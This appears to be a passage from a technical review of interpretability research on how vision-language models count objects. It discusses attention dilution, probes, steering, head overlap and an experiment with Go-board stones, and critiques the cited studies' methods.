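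The researchers also asked the model yes-or-no questions of the form "There are *K* umbrellas in the image", with *K* from 0 to 100. The model answered yes over a narrow range of numbers when the picture showed a few clearly visible umbrellas, and over a wide, patchy range when the picture was crowded or blurred.

They compare this with subitizing, the human ability to take in up to about four items at a glance. According to *Subitizing, unlike estimation, does not process sets in parallel*, people's errors are below 3% on such small sets and grow in proportion to the number on larger ones. *Topographic numerosity maps cover subitizing and estimation ranges* notes that researchers disagree about whether people have a separate system for small sets. A model that has to answer immediately with a number probably can't count the items one by one, so the fair comparison is with a person who sees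 the picture only briefly.

A later paper with the same first author suggests that the blurring needs no special mechanism for small numbers. Che, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Why MLLMs Struggle to Count*, point out that attention weights must add up to 1, so each further object adds less than the one before. Suppose a head attends to *M* image tokens, *n* of them contain one object each, and an object token receives *r* times the weight of a background token. The total weight on objects is then:

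*A*(*n*) = *n* · *r* / (*M* + *n* · (*r* − 1))

With 144 tokens and *r* = 50, this share rises from 26% to 41% between one dot and two, from 59% to 64% between four and five, and only from 77% to 79% between nine and ten. If the head's output depends on the share, nine and ten are much harder to tell apart than one and two, and the difficulty increases gradually, with no sudden change after four. The formula is a simplification because it describes a single head and assumes that all objects look alike.

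Measurements on Qwen3-VL-8B in the same paper fit it reasonably well. The distance between the average activations for neighbouring counts, divided by the spread within each count, averaged 1.0 for counts one to ten and was 0.56 for nine against ten. Uneven training data can't be the whole explanation either, because a small vision network trained on equally many images of every count still reached 98% accuracy for one to three objects but only 81% for four to ten.

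Accuracy also declines gradually in *NumerosityVLM*, where Fu and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions about computer-generated pictures. The four best open-weight models averaged 95% for one to four objects, 86% for five to 20, and 52% for 20 to 100. These wide ranges could hide a small drop just after four, but a sharp one is unlikely.

### Training the model only to count

Che and colleagues next trained three models to count better and tested whether other abilities improved as well. The training set had 8,000 simple images, half with black dots and half with coloured polygons, and each showed one to ten objects. The method has three parts:

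- Plain fine-tuning adjusts the attention parameters in all layers, using only the number in the answer as the training signal.
- An attention penalty, applied in layers 2 and 18 to 22 of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, pushes the heads to attend to the objects.
- Temperature tuning needs no training. It multiplies the scores *s* of the important heads, which concentrates their attention on fewer tokens.

The researchers tested the models on two sets of counting questions that differ from the training images. One has 180 photorealistic pictures from an image generator, and the other, PixMo-Count, has real photographs. They also used three general benchmarks: MMMU (questions from 30 academic subjects), RealWorldQA (everyday scenes) and MathVista (maths problems with diagrams, charts and photographs). These are the percentages of correct answers for Qwen2.5-VL-7B as they added each part:

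| Version | Generated pictures | PixMo-Count | MMMU | RealWorldQA | MathVista |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 73.48 | 58.79 | 54.89 | 61.96 | 57.30 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 79.78 | 61.67 | 56.00 | 63.14 | 58.10 |
| With attention penalty | 82.34 | 63.32 | 56.11 | 64.05 | 58.20 |
| With temperature tuning | 84.83 | 64.15 | 56.33 | 64.14 | 58.30 |

The full method raised counting accuracy by 8.36 percentage points on average and accuracy on general benchmarks by 1.54. Plain fine-tuning, which doesn't use the analysis of the heads, accounts for 4.59 and 1.03 of those points, respectively. The two parts that build on the analysis therefore add almost half of the counting gain but only about 0.5 points on the general benchmarks.

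The average gain of 1.54 points on general benchmarks is small, equivalent to about 13 more correct answers out of 900 on MMMU, 17 out of 765 on RealWorldQA and 10 out of 1,000 on MathVista. It is probably more than noise, because all three models improved on all three benchmarks, by an average of 1.93 points for Qwen3-VL-8B and 0.93 for LLaVA-1.5-7B. But some of the benchmark questions may require counting, and the researchers do not report the gains without those questions.

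As a control, Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to name the colour or shape of a single object. Its accuracy on shapes rose from 78.1% to 99.8%, but its general scores fell by 0.3 points on average. They conclude that counting in particular exercises the model's general reasoning. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the control used 4,960 images, compared with 8,000 for the counting training, and allowed a smaller change to the model's parameters. The model also had less to learn, since it could already name most of the shapes.

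The later ConvStack experiment in *Why MLLMs Struggle to Count* had mixed results outside counting. It added a small component to Qwen3-VL-8B that combines information from neighbouring image tokens, and trained about 0.5% of the parameters on counting alone. Accuracy on PixMo-Count rose from 65.46% to 75.19%. Scores on MMMU and RealWorldQA rose by 0.9 and 0.4 points, while MathVista fell by 1.6. The language layers were frozen, so their attention heads could not change. The mixed results are therefore consistent with the earlier gains having come from strengthening shared heads, but also with counting practice doing little for general reasoning.

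### Do other tasks use the same heads?

To explain the general gains, Che and colleagues compared the heads that matter for counting with those that matter for other tasks. For each task, they replaced one head's output at a time with its average over the dataset, and noted the 20 heads whose replacement lowered the right answer's logit most. They then measured the overlap between two tasks with the Jaccard similarity:

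*J* = (heads in both sets) / (heads in at least one set)

If two tasks share 10 of their top 20 heads, the two sets contain 30 different heads in total, so *J* is 10/30, or one third. Counting had a *J* above one third with the tasks that involve more reasoning, so it shared more than half of its top 20 heads with each of them. Naming colours shared few heads with any other task.

Two random sets of 20 heads out of 784 would share about half a head on average, so the overlap is far above chance. But random heads are a weak comparison, because some heads matter for almost any question. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026), a study of shared heads in text tasks, therefore also compares the overlap with that of heads shuffled within their own layers. The form of the answer may also affect the overlap. Counting questions have numeric answers, as MathVista questions often do, whereas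 colour questions are answered with a word. Late heads that write digits would therefore appear in both counting and MathVista even if the model solved the two tasks in unrelated ways.

An overlap of a third, as Che and colleagues found, is not strong evidence that two tasks share a method, because circuits for unrelated tasks can also overlap. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared the circuits for six tasks, including addition and science questions, in five text-only models. Circuits of attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.56, even though many of the tasks were unrelated. With the method that gave this figure, switching off another task's circuit hurt performance on a task almost as much as switching off its own (a difference of 0.7 percentage points). For circuits of individual neurons, the difference was 29.4 points.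 The two overlap figures are not directly comparable, because Che and colleagues did not include feed-forward blocks, which were 14 of the 17 components common to all six tasks in Llama-3.2-3B.

A moderate overlap between two tasks' circuits is also weak evidence that one circuit can perform the other task. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) reports an overlap of 0.58 between the circuits for two text tasks, naming the country for a given capital and naming the category a thing belongs to. The category circuit reproduced 0.61 of the model's performance on capitals, but the capital circuit reproduced only 0.2 of the model's performance on categories.

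Other work on vision-language models suggests that different functions use more separate sets of heads. *Investigating The Functional Roles of Attention Heads in Vision Language Models* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) used probes to find heads for eight functions, such as recognising objects, recalling knowledge and mathematical reasoning. The patterns of important heads were only weakly correlated between functions. Suppressing the heads for one function reduced performance on it much more than suppressing the heads for another. However, the study treats counting, arithmetic, comparison and logic as a single function, so its results would not show whether counting shares heads with other mathematical tasks.

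A stronger test of reuse changes the shared heads and checks whether the rest of the circuit responds as predicted. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) ran this test on GPT-2 Medium, a small text model, using two tasks: working out who receives a gift in a sentence, and naming the colour of an object from a list. The circuits for the two tasks shared 25 of 32 heads (78%). Four heads that help the model rule out wrong names in the gift task sent an unclear signal in the colour task. Adjusting these heads to behave as they do in the gift task raised accuracy on colours from 49.6% to 93.7%, and later heads changed as expected from the gift circuit.

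Even that kind of evidence would not show that two tasks share a representation of number. A head copies whatever its weights select, so the same head could move a count in one task and the name of a colour in another. Different heads could also carry the same representation, since Nikankin and colleagues found that largely different components can do the same job for typed and pictured inputs. To settle the question, an experimenter would have to move content from one task to another, as Feucht and colleagues did when they copied a typed sum into a question about months. The experimenter could save the output of head 26 in layer 26 while the model counts five dots, then insert it while the model answers a different question, such as how many years separate two dates on a poster. If the answer then became five, the head would be writing the number in a form that both tasks use.

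## Counting beyond the numbers seen in training

If a model represents 75 stones in a picture the same way as 75 letters in a text, it should be able to count 75 stones even if it has learned that number only from text. Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, tested this on a small model trained from scratch, so they knew which numbers appeared in its training data as text and which as images. The model counted letters perfectly up to 99. It counted stones perfectly up to 49, the largest number in its training images, and miscounted every board with more. Pang and colleagues conclude that images and text have separate number spaces inside the model, but their evidence is not enough to show this.

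### A small model and a Go board

The model is a tiny vision-language model whose vision encoder and language part each have two layers, with two attention heads per layer and vectors of 32 values. The images show a Go board, a grid of 19 by 19 points, and the task is to count the black stones. Every stone is 14 pixels wide, exactly the size of an image patch, so each of the 361 points becomes one image token. The boards also contain white stones, and their number differs from the number of black stones by up to 30, so the model cannot rely on how full the board looks.

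The language part first learned to count a given letter in strings of 361 characters, with up to 99 copies of the letter. The whole model then learned to count stones on boards with 0 to 49 black stones. It continued training on text during this stage so that it wouldn't lose the ability to count letters. Like the Qwen models, it writes numbers digit by digit.

Up to 49 items, the model was 100% accurate on both letters and stones. From 50 to 99, it was still 100% accurate on letters but 0% accurate on stones. From 100 to 120, a range it had not seen in training in either form, its accuracy on letters also collapsed.

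Pang and colleagues say the model learned the rule of counting from text, and they ask why it can't apply the rule to pictures. But a model with a general rule should not collapse at 100, although this one had also never had to write a three-digit number. *Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively* (Chang and Bisk, 2024) reports that simple recurrent networks, an older design that reads its input one token at a time, easily learned to count past their training range, while transformers needed help from their position encodings to do so. The small model may therefore have had no general counting skill to transfer from letters to stones.

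### The hidden-number probe

To find out where image counting fails, Pang and colleagues divide it into three stages. The model has to see the stones as separate objects, sense how many there are, and name the number. They check the first stage with a probe on the output of the vision encoder. The probe looks at one image token at a time and gives a 1 if it detects a black stone there and a 0 if it doesn't. The sum over the board is what they call the hidden number:

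*N*(hidden) = *f*(*z*(1)) + *f*(*z*(2)) + … + *f*(*z*(361))

Here *z*(*i*) is the vector for point *i*, and *f* is the probe. They trained the probe only on boards with up to 49 black stones, then compared the hidden number with the true number and with the model's answer:

vision gap = |*N*(hidden) − *N*(true)|

language gap = |*N*(hidden) − *N*(answer)|

Suppose a board has 75 black stones, 60 white ones and 226 empty points, and the model answers 49. If the probe gives a 1 at each black stone and a 0 everywhere else, the hidden number is 75, the vision gap is 0 and the language gap is 26. If the encoder blurred neighbouring stones together and the probe missed five black ones, the hidden number would be 70, the vision gap 5 and the language gap 21.

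The vision gap stayed close to zero from 0 to 120 stones, while the language gap rose sharply at 50. The failure on crowded boards must therefore occur after the encoder.

However, the experimenter's code, not the model, computes the hidden number by adding up the probe's 361 separate yes-or-no predictions. A board with 75 stones gives the probe nothing new to classify, because every point is empty, black or white, as on the training boards. Since each stone fills one patch, a classifier given only the raw pixels of each patch would produce the same total. If the model stored the total, one of its vectors would contain a pattern that means 75 and that the model can use, like the counts that Hasani and colleagues copied from one list into another.

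Probes on the later layers have the same limit. Pang and colleagues trained one for each layer of the encoder and the language part, again on boards with up to 49 stones, and all of them were 100% accurate on boards with 50 to 99. A classifier trained on totals up to 49 would have no label for 75, so these probes must also be detecting individual stones. Their accuracy shows that an image token still marks its point as black after every layer, which is a much weaker finding than Pang and colleagues' conclusion that the exact number survives to the last layer.

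### Hiding stones from the model

Pang and colleagues tested whether the answer depends on the tokens that the probe picks out. They masked up to five of the stones the probe had found, so that attention could not read from their tokens. If the model counts those tokens, masking *k* stones should lower its answer by exactly *k*, for example from 30 to 27 when three are masked.

This happened almost every time when Pang and colleagues masked one to three stones, and slightly less often with four. With five, the answer was right in only about three quarters of cases (the appendix gives both 77.2% and 73.25%). They suspect that masking so many tokens disturbs how the model distributes its attention.

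The test is good evidence that each stone's token adds one to the answer. But each stone corresponds to one token here, so masking three stones is nearly the same as showing the model a board with three fewer, and a model that counts stones by any method should pass. The paper describes no control that masks white stones or empty points, and the test covers only boards with up to 49 stones, where the model already counts perfectly.

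### Comparing a board with a string of letters

The second stage is sensing how many stones there are. Here the model got a board and a string of letters and had to write "True" if the number of black stones equalled the number of times a given letter appeared, and "False" otherwise. Half the pairs matched. The training boards again had at most 49 black stones.

On boards with 50 to 99 stones, the model never names the right number, but it was more than 70% accurate at this comparison. Its accuracy began to decline around the middle of that range, and on larger boards it was guessing. The paper's introduction mentions a correct match between 110 stones and 110 letters, which is hard to reconcile with the guessing on larger boards.

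An accuracy of 70% is well above the 50% expected from guessing, but a model that knew the answer for only 40% of the pairs and guessed on the rest would also score 70%. The paper doesn't report how far apart the numbers in the unequal pairs were. If many pairs were like 75 stones and 30 letters, a rough sense of quantity would be enough, and the result would not show that the model represents the exact number.

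To judge even roughly whether 75 stones match 75 letters, the model has to bring both quantities into some common form. It did so for numbers of stones that its training images never contained, which is some evidence against the claim of separate number spaces.

### Naming the number

Pang and colleagues locate the failure in the third stage, partly because of which wrong answers the model gives. On boards beyond its training range, its answers cluster at 49, at small numbers such as 5 and 6, and at an empty reply, whereas a model that was merely unsure about 75 stones might answer 72 or 78. The researchers infer that the model has not learned to map large visual quantities to written numbers, so it falls back on familiar answers.

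The 5s and 6s may have a simpler explanation, because the model writes its answers digit by digit. No training board had 50 or more stones, so any answer that began with a 5 was just 5. A model that correctly began its answer for 57 stones with a 5 might therefore stop after one digit. If so, the 5s should come mostly from boards with 50 to 59 stones and the 6s from boards with 60 to 69. Pang and colleagues treat these answers as hallucinations of small numbers.

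Training also discouraged large answers. Each step raised the probability of the right answer and lowered the others, and no training picture had an answer above 49. The model could therefore have learned never to give a larger number for a picture, even if it represented the quantity well.

### Does the model have two number spaces?

Pang and colleagues' explanation, the "fractured magnitude hypothesis", is that vision-language models learn separate representations of quantity for images and text, rather than one number space that covers both. A model may then represent 75 well in text and 75 stones well in a picture, but be unable to connect the two unless it has seen them paired in training.

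For direct evidence, they removed attention heads one at a time, from the top layer down, and kept the smallest set the model needed to answer correctly. In 73.58% of 6,400 test cases, the set for counting stones and the set for counting letters shared no heads.

The language part of this model has only four heads, so the two tasks could use different heads by chance. If each task needed one head, chosen at random, they would use different heads 75% of the time. If each needed two, they would have no head in common one time in six. The apparent separation is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many heads each task uses. Different heads could also write the number in the same form.

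A more direct test would be to patch the last-position vector from a run on 40 letters into a run on 30 stones. If the model then answered 40, that would show that both tasks share a representation of the number. The paper reports no such swap. *Beyond the Readout* used swaps of this kind in Gemma 4 12B, a far larger model, and found that typed and drawn sums share one arrangement of numbers after a rotation and rescaling, but its pictures contained digits rather than objects to count.

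### The same test on a full-size model

Pang and colleagues repeated the analysis on the open-weight model Qwen3-VL-32B. They used a smaller board of 6 by 6 points with 0 to 20 black stones, each drawn 32 pixels wide so that it again filled one image token. They report that other open models could not count reliably even below ten on this task.

The model counted small numbers of letters with 100% accuracy and larger numbers with more than 50% accuracy. Its accuracy at counting stones dropped after five and was close to zero by 15. The count decoded from its hidden states was off by less than 0.1 on average, so the encoder again represented the stones separately. Probes on the language layers were more than 99% accurate through the first 40 layers and slightly less accurate in the last 20 or so.

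Wrong answers for letters were usually one too high or too low, whereas those for stones were widely scattered. Pang and colleagues interpret this as a counting procedure with a small, constant error for text and guesswork for images. But the prompt told the model to write out a check before its answer, such as a count for each row of the board. Errors in this written working may partly explain the scatter, and a probe on the encoder can't detect them.

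The result suggests that the language layers make poor use of what the encoder supplies. It doesn't show a failure to count beyond the training range, because Qwen3-VL's training images almost certainly included many scenes with more than five objects, and the paper calls this part an interpolation test. Other groups have reached a similar view of smaller counts. Alghisi, Roccabruna and colleagues (2025), in *[De|Re]constructing VLMs' Reasoning in Counting*, traced errors on up to nine objects to the output layer, and *The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (2026) found that the true count could be decoded well before the layers where the model settles on its answer.

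Pang and colleagues conclude that more training data alone won't solve the problem and that models need a design or training method that enforces a single number space. Their experiments don't test the claim about data, because they never varied its amount or variety. Differences between current models also make that claim doubtful. Jia and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL-32B could reliably count about seven dots, while Gemini 3.7 Flash could count about 150. Part of that gap may come from hidden reasoning. Gemini 3.7 Flash generated a median of 480 hidden tokens before each answer, and 3,146 when the picture had 150 dots, whereas the Qwen models generated none. The gap shows that a failure at 15 stones is not a fixed limit of vision-language models, but it doesn't show that more data is enough.

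### Number and area in the vision encoder

When all the stones on a Go board are the same size, the total black area always grows with the number of black stones. Testolin, Dolfi and colleagues (2020), in *Visual sense of number vs. sense of magnitude in humans and machines*, describe a long debate about the same problem in human perception, over whether people perceive number itself or estimate it from features that usually grow with it, such as area and density.

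Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *NumerosityVLM*, made 10,800 images to separate these features. The images show apples, butterflies or human figures, in twelve quantities from 1 to 100 and under six conditions. In the baseline condition, every object has the same size, so the total area grows with the number of objects. A second condition keeps the total area fixed, and a third keeps the objects within a region whose outline is roughly constant. The other three remove texture, then shape, then colour, until only grey dots are left.

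They gave seven models multiple-choice questions about these images. They also gave each model's language part the sentence "The number is *n*" for every *n* from 1 to 100 and found the direction along which the activations varied most. The last column shows how well the order of the numbers along that direction matches their true order, where 1 is a perfect match:

| Model | Correct answers | Order of written numbers |
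|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-1B | 15.6% | 0.81 |
| CLIP-ViT-B/32 | 20.4% | 0.61 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 27.2% | 0.49 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 71.3% | 0.94 |
| InternVL3-8B | 77.2% | 0.92 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 77.7% | 0.90 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.0% | 0.92 |

Of the seven models, the four that count well also represent written numbers in the most orderly way. The association is loose because there are so few models, and InternVL3-1B has the lowest counting score despite its fairly orderly representations.

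To see what drives accuracy, Fu and colleagues ran an analysis of variance. Its measure, partial ω², estimates how much of the variation a factor explains once the other factors in the analysis are set aside:

partial ω² = (variance due to the factor) / (variance due to the factor + unexplained variance)

The choice of model had a far larger effect (0.325) than visual conditions such as texture and spacing (0.005) or the kind of object (0.001). Fu and colleagues attribute this to architecture, but the seven models also differ in size, age and training data. Even the four best models were far less accurate on large sets than on small ones, but the analysis did not include the number of objects as a factor, so it doesn't compare the effect of quantity with that of model choice.

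When the total area of the objects was held fixed, the four best models improved slightly, from 77.8% to 79.1%, and the other three rose from 20.2% to 32.2%. This suggests that the models don't rely on total area, but fixing it also made the task easier. With a fixed total, fewer objects means larger ones, so every picture with fewer than 100 objects showed them larger than the baseline picture did.

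Fu and colleagues then trained linear probes on each layer, from the first patch vectors to the last language layer, in most cases using the average of all the patch vectors. The probes could decode the number of objects from this average in the early encoder layers of every model. Some encoders also have a summary token, which contained little information about the number at first but as much as the average in deeper layers. By the end of the encoder, the number was easy to decode in strong and weak models alike. The weak models then lost this information in the later language layers, while the strong ones kept it.

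The early result has a simple possible cause. For these probes, Fu and colleagues used pictures of coloured dots that all have the same size. If a dot covers *c* of the *M* patches, an empty patch has the vector *b*, and a dot patch has the vector *d*, the average for *n* dots is:

average(*n*) = *b* + (*n* · *c* / *M*) · (*d* − *b*)

The average moves along a straight line as dots are added, so a linear probe can read the number before the encoder has computed anything. But the probe could equally well be reading the area the dots cover. As with the hidden number, part of the count comes from the experimenter's own arithmetic. Probing the pictures with a fixed total area would have been a stricter test for number. The later split between strong and weak models is more informative because both groups were given the same pictures, but Fu and colleagues point out that their probes show only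 correlations.

The encoders of larger and newer models also pass on enough information to recover a count. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) trained a small network to read each image token separately and add up the results by colour, much like the hidden-number probe. In Qwen3.5-27B, the network could still recover the counts after the step that merges 676 vectors per image into 169 and passes them to the language layers. Because the network again does the adding, a low score from a simpler probe would not have shown that the information was missing.

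### Is three dots the same as a written 3?

Number may already be split up inside the vision encoder, before any text is involved. In *Do vision models know that three is three?*, Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026) compared 46 vision encoders on four kinds of picture: dots, raised fingers, rendered spheres and handwritten digits. Within each kind, they paired pictures of two with similar pictures of three and subtracted one picture's vector from the other's. If the encoder represents the step from two to three consistently, these differences should point in about the same direction. They measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

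The differences agreed more than chance predicts in every test within one kind of picture, but in only 46.9% of tests between kinds. In an encoder trained only to label images, 8 of the 12 comparisons between kinds were no better than chance. In CLIP, an encoder trained to match images with their captions, all 12 were better than chance, though the similarities were modest, at 0.08 to 0.29 compared with 0.51 to 0.74 within a kind. The step from two dots to three had a similarity of 0.13 to 0.17 with the step from a handwritten 2 to a handwritten 3.

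Among the 46 encoders, those with more consistent directions within each kind of picture also tended to agree more between kinds. The degree to which number is represented in a unified way therefore seems to vary with an encoder's training, which fits poorly with a fixed division into separate spaces. Sonthalia and colleagues observed this pattern across existing models and do not claim that one property causes the other. They also measured only the step from two to three, well inside the range where vision-language models count reliably, so the shared direction might not extend to the step from 49 to 50.

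## Wrong answers when the right count is still decodable

A vision-language model can answer "six" when shown seven circles, even though a probe can decode seven from its activations. The model may have counted correctly but failed to put the result into words, or the probe may have computed the number itself from traces of the circles that the model never combined into a count. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 favour the first explanation. They show convincingly that the right number is decodable, but their evidence that the model counted correctly is weaker.

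### Three probes on the same activations

*The Count Is There, but Misaligned* compares InternVL2 models with one and four billion parameters and Qwen3-VL models with two and eight billion. The researchers drew four sets of 1,170 pictures, each showing one to nine circles, squares or triangles on a white background. The sets differ in whether the objects in a picture share a colour and whether they share a shape. The two InternVL2 models counted the objects correctly in 24% to 43% of the pictures, depending on the set, while Qwen3-VL-8B did so in 67% to 92%.

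At every layer, the researchers saved the vector at the last text position and trained three probes on it. One predicts the true count, one predicts the number the model will answer, and one predicts whether that answer is wrong. If the model answers "six" to a picture of seven circles, the three targets are 7, 6 and "wrong". The first two probes differ only in their training labels, which match whenever the model counts correctly.

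This method comes from Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, who applied it to typed three-digit sums in the small model Gemma 2 2B. They also designed the circular probe, which looks for a number in the form of an angle, like the period-10 circle that some models use for written numbers. The probe learns two directions, *w*(1) and *w*(2), and reads the activation vector *x* as follows:

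angle = atan2(*w*(1) · *x*, *w*(2) · *x*)

count = 10 · angle / 2π

The function atan2 gives the angle of a point from its two coordinates. The circle has ten places, 36 degrees apart. If the first product is 0.95 and the second is −0.31, the angle is 108 degrees and the count is 3. Doubling both products doesn't change the angle, so the probe ignores the length of the vector.

The researchers compared this with three other designs. A linear probe predicts the count as one weighted sum, a logistic probe has separate weights for each of the nine numbers and picks the highest score, and the third design is a small neural network. The linear probe did poorly, especially in later layers, so the count does not simply grow along one line there. The other designs mostly reached an F1 score above 80%, a measure that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, and they were nearly perfect on Qwen3-VL-8B.

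The probes for the true count peaked in earlier layers than the probes for the model's answer, which scored best near the end. The researchers infer that the models encode the right count well before they settle on an answer. But the order would be the same if the earlier layers held only enough information about the objects for a probe to work out their number. The model's answer, including any mistake, depends on every later layer, so it should be hard to predict early on.

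### Overlap between the two probes' directions

If the model's answer drew on the decodable count, the two probes might be expected to read the same directions. To check this, the researchers took each probe's weights and extracted the *k* perpendicular directions that matter most to it. They placed these in the columns of two matrices, *U*(true) and *U*(answer), and calculated:

overlap = (*ρ*(1) + *ρ*(2) + … + *ρ*(*k*)) / *k*

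The *ρ* values are the singular values of *U*(true)ᵀ · *U*(answer). Each is the cosine of the angle between two directions, one from each probe, after matching the directions as closely as possible. If two probes read planes that share one direction and are otherwise perpendicular, the values are 1 and 0, so the overlap is 0.5. Two probes that read the same plane with different axes have an overlap of 1. The measure adapts SVCCA, a method that normally compares sets of activations.

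The overlap was close to zero for the circular probes and the neural networks, and higher but still limited for the linear probes. The researchers conclude that the models encode the right count in directions only weakly connected to those that produce the answer.

The low overlap may come from the probes and not from the models. Each training set had only 936 pictures, while the activation vectors have about a thousand values or more, so many different directions can separate the nine counts equally well. Two random planes in a 2,000-dimensional space have an overlap of about 0.03. The study lacks a comparison between two probes that both predict the true count but start from different random weights. If they overlapped just as little, we could learn nothing about the model from the low score. Qwen3-VL-8B would suit this test because it was right on 92% of the pictures in one set, so the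 two original probes had almost the same labels.

The researchers also took each probe from the layer where it worked best, and this layer often differed between the two probes. Overlap fell as the distance between the layers grew, but it was also low for probes from nearby layers, so distance doesn't fully explain the low overlap.

### Predicting mistakes

The third kind of probe, the error detector, came in four versions. Two flag an answer when a true-count probe and an answer probe disagree, and the other two learn directly from examples of right and wrong answers. The detectors were almost perfect on the InternVL2 models and less accurate on the Qwen3-VL models, which the researchers attribute to having fewer mistakes to train on. On InternVL2-1B they scored above 90%, although the probes for that model's answers reached only 60% to 65%.

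These F1 scores are hard to compare because they depend on how often a model is wrong. Assuming F1 treats mistakes as the cases to find, a detector that flagged every picture would score 85% for InternVL2-1B, which miscounted about 74% of the drawn pictures. It would score 14% for Qwen3-VL-8B on that model's easiest set, where the model miscounted about 18 of the 234 test pictures. Sun and colleagues avoided this problem by using equal numbers of right and wrong sums. Their detectors were over 90% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing.

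A detector may also succeed without access to the right count. Models make more mistakes on crowded pictures, so a detector can learn to flag those pictures. The researchers suggest this may be why the detectors they trained on the vision encoder also scored highly. A detector could use the same shortcut in the language layers, where Che and colleagues found a head whose decoded words included "difficult" for larger counts. Testing a detector only on pictures with the same number of objects would remove the shortcut.

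A cleaner measure is how often a true-count probe is right on only the inputs the model got wrong. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues, 2026) reported this for seven text-only models that counted the words in lists of 3 to 15 words. On the miscounted lists, the probe gave the true count 85% to 96% of the time, compared with about 7% for a probe trained on shuffled labels. A probe for the number the model wrote was right only 40% to 76% of the time. But longer lists also make longer prompts, so the true-count probe's accuracy may partly come from prompt length.

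### Steering towards the known answer

To find out whether the decoded directions affect the answer, the researchers behind *The Count Is There, but Misaligned* steered InternVL2-1B. They used the logistic probe for the true count, which has one weight vector *w* for each number, at the layer where it worked best. For a picture of seven objects that the model counts as six, the edit is:

*d* = (*w*(7) − *w*(6)) / ‖*w*(7) − *w*(6)‖

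*x*(new) = *x* + *α* · RMS(*x*) · *d*

RMS(*x*) is the typical size of one value in *x*, and *α*, which ranges from 5 to 65, sets the strength. InternVL2-1B's vectors have 896 values, so at *α* = 30 the added vector is about as long as *x*.

Accuracy rose from about 27% to 46% on pictures with mixed colours and shapes, and by 6 to 8 percentage points on two other sets. Random directions gave no clear improvement and lowered accuracy as the strength increased.

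The 7 in the formula is the true count, which the experimenters took from the picture's label. The edit therefore pushed the model towards the right answer for every miscounted picture, and any direction with some control over the output would raise accuracy. The result shows that the probe's directions can change the model's answer, but not that the model represented a 7 before the edit. Even with this help, the model still miscounted more than half of the pictures.

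A random direction is a weak control. In 896 dimensions it is almost perpendicular to any direction that affects the choice of digit, so it rules out only the possibility that any large disturbance helps. Steering towards a wrong number would be more informative. If a push from 6 to 3 worked as well as a push from 6 to 7, the directions would be a general way to change the answer, with no special link to the right count. The experimenters could also steer towards whatever number the probe decodes, without using the label. If accuracy still rose, the correction would have come from the model's own activations.

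At high strengths, steering lowered accuracy below its starting point, so the experiment must have changed some right answers. The formula does not explain this. When the model's answer is already right, the two weight vectors are the same and their difference is zero, so steering should leave that answer alone.

Steering often makes right answers wrong. Gemma 2 27B often gives an even number for a list of odd length, and Ait Hou and colleagues steered it with a direction built from average activations. At best this corrected about 28% of the mistakes they targeted, while accuracy on lists the model had counted correctly fell from 100% to 35%.

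### Telling the model that it is wrong

The researchers also used their detectors to decide when a model should try again. If a detector flags an answer, the model sees the picture and question again, along with its previous answer and the words "That's definitely wrong. The correct count should be:". Accuracy rose by an average of 5.3 percentage points across the four drawn sets and the four models. The largest gain was 15.6 points, for InternVL2-4B on pictures with mixed colours and shapes.

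The researchers compared this with giving the same number of randomly chosen pictures a second attempt, and with giving every picture one. The table shows the average accuracy over the four drawn sets and CountBench, a set of photographs:

| Model | One attempt | Second attempt, random pictures | Second attempt, all pictures | Second attempt, flagged pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-1B | 28.9% | 30.3% | 31.1% | 36.0% |
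| InternVL2-4B | 41.7% | 46.1% | 48.4% | 49.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 69.5% | 69.9% | 71.3% | 71.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 81.8% | 83.4% | 87.5% | 87.4% |

For three of the four models, asking again about every picture worked almost as well as using the detector to choose which pictures to ask about again. Asking about every picture did better in 7 of the 20 combinations of model and picture set, including the one with the 15.6-point gain, where accuracy rose from 34.6% to 50.2% with the detector and to 50.9% without it. The detector mostly saves computing time. It added much accuracy only for InternVL2-1B, because a second attempt on every picture also makes some right answers wrong.

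The prompt also tells the model that its answer is wrong, which leaves eight possible numbers if the detector was right. A model that picked one of them at random would be right 12.5% of the time. InternVL2-1B corrected 8% to 17% of its flagged mistakes, about what guessing would produce. Qwen3-VL-8B corrected 25% to 61%, well above random guessing. But if most of its mistakes were off by one, it could correct about half of them by trying a neighbouring number.

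A prompt asking for a careful step-by-step recount raised InternVL2-1B's accuracy by 16.7 points on one set, compared with 6.9 points for the "definitely wrong" prompt. None of these prompts gives the model the count that the probe decoded. The gains show that a detector can find likely mistakes, but they are not evidence that the model already had the right number.

### Retraining only the output layer

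Alghisi, Roccabruna and colleagues (2025) concluded in *[De|Re]constructing VLMs' Reasoning in Counting* that the output layer is at fault when a model answers wrongly even though its last layer holds the right count. They placed one to nine shapes on a black nine-by-nine grid and trained linear probes on several layers of five vision-language models. In LLaVA-OneVision-7B, a probe on the final vector at the last position was nearly perfect, while the model's own answers were about 30 percentage points less accurate. The other models showed a similar gap.

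They then retrained the output layer alone and left all other parameters unchanged. The 4,860 training pictures showed white shapes and coloured plus signs, none of which appeared in the test pictures. In a separate experiment, they retrained and tested the output layer on photographs. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Model | Drawn shapes, before | Drawn shapes, after | Photographs, before | Photographs, after |
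|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 52.3 | 73.5 | 67.1 | 70.5 |
| LLaVA-Interleave-7B | 45.7 | 66.6 | 46.3 | 51.0 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 67.5 | 81.1 | 46.1 | 49.7 |
| PaliGemma 2 10B | 74.9 | 89.3 | 66.7 | 74.3 |
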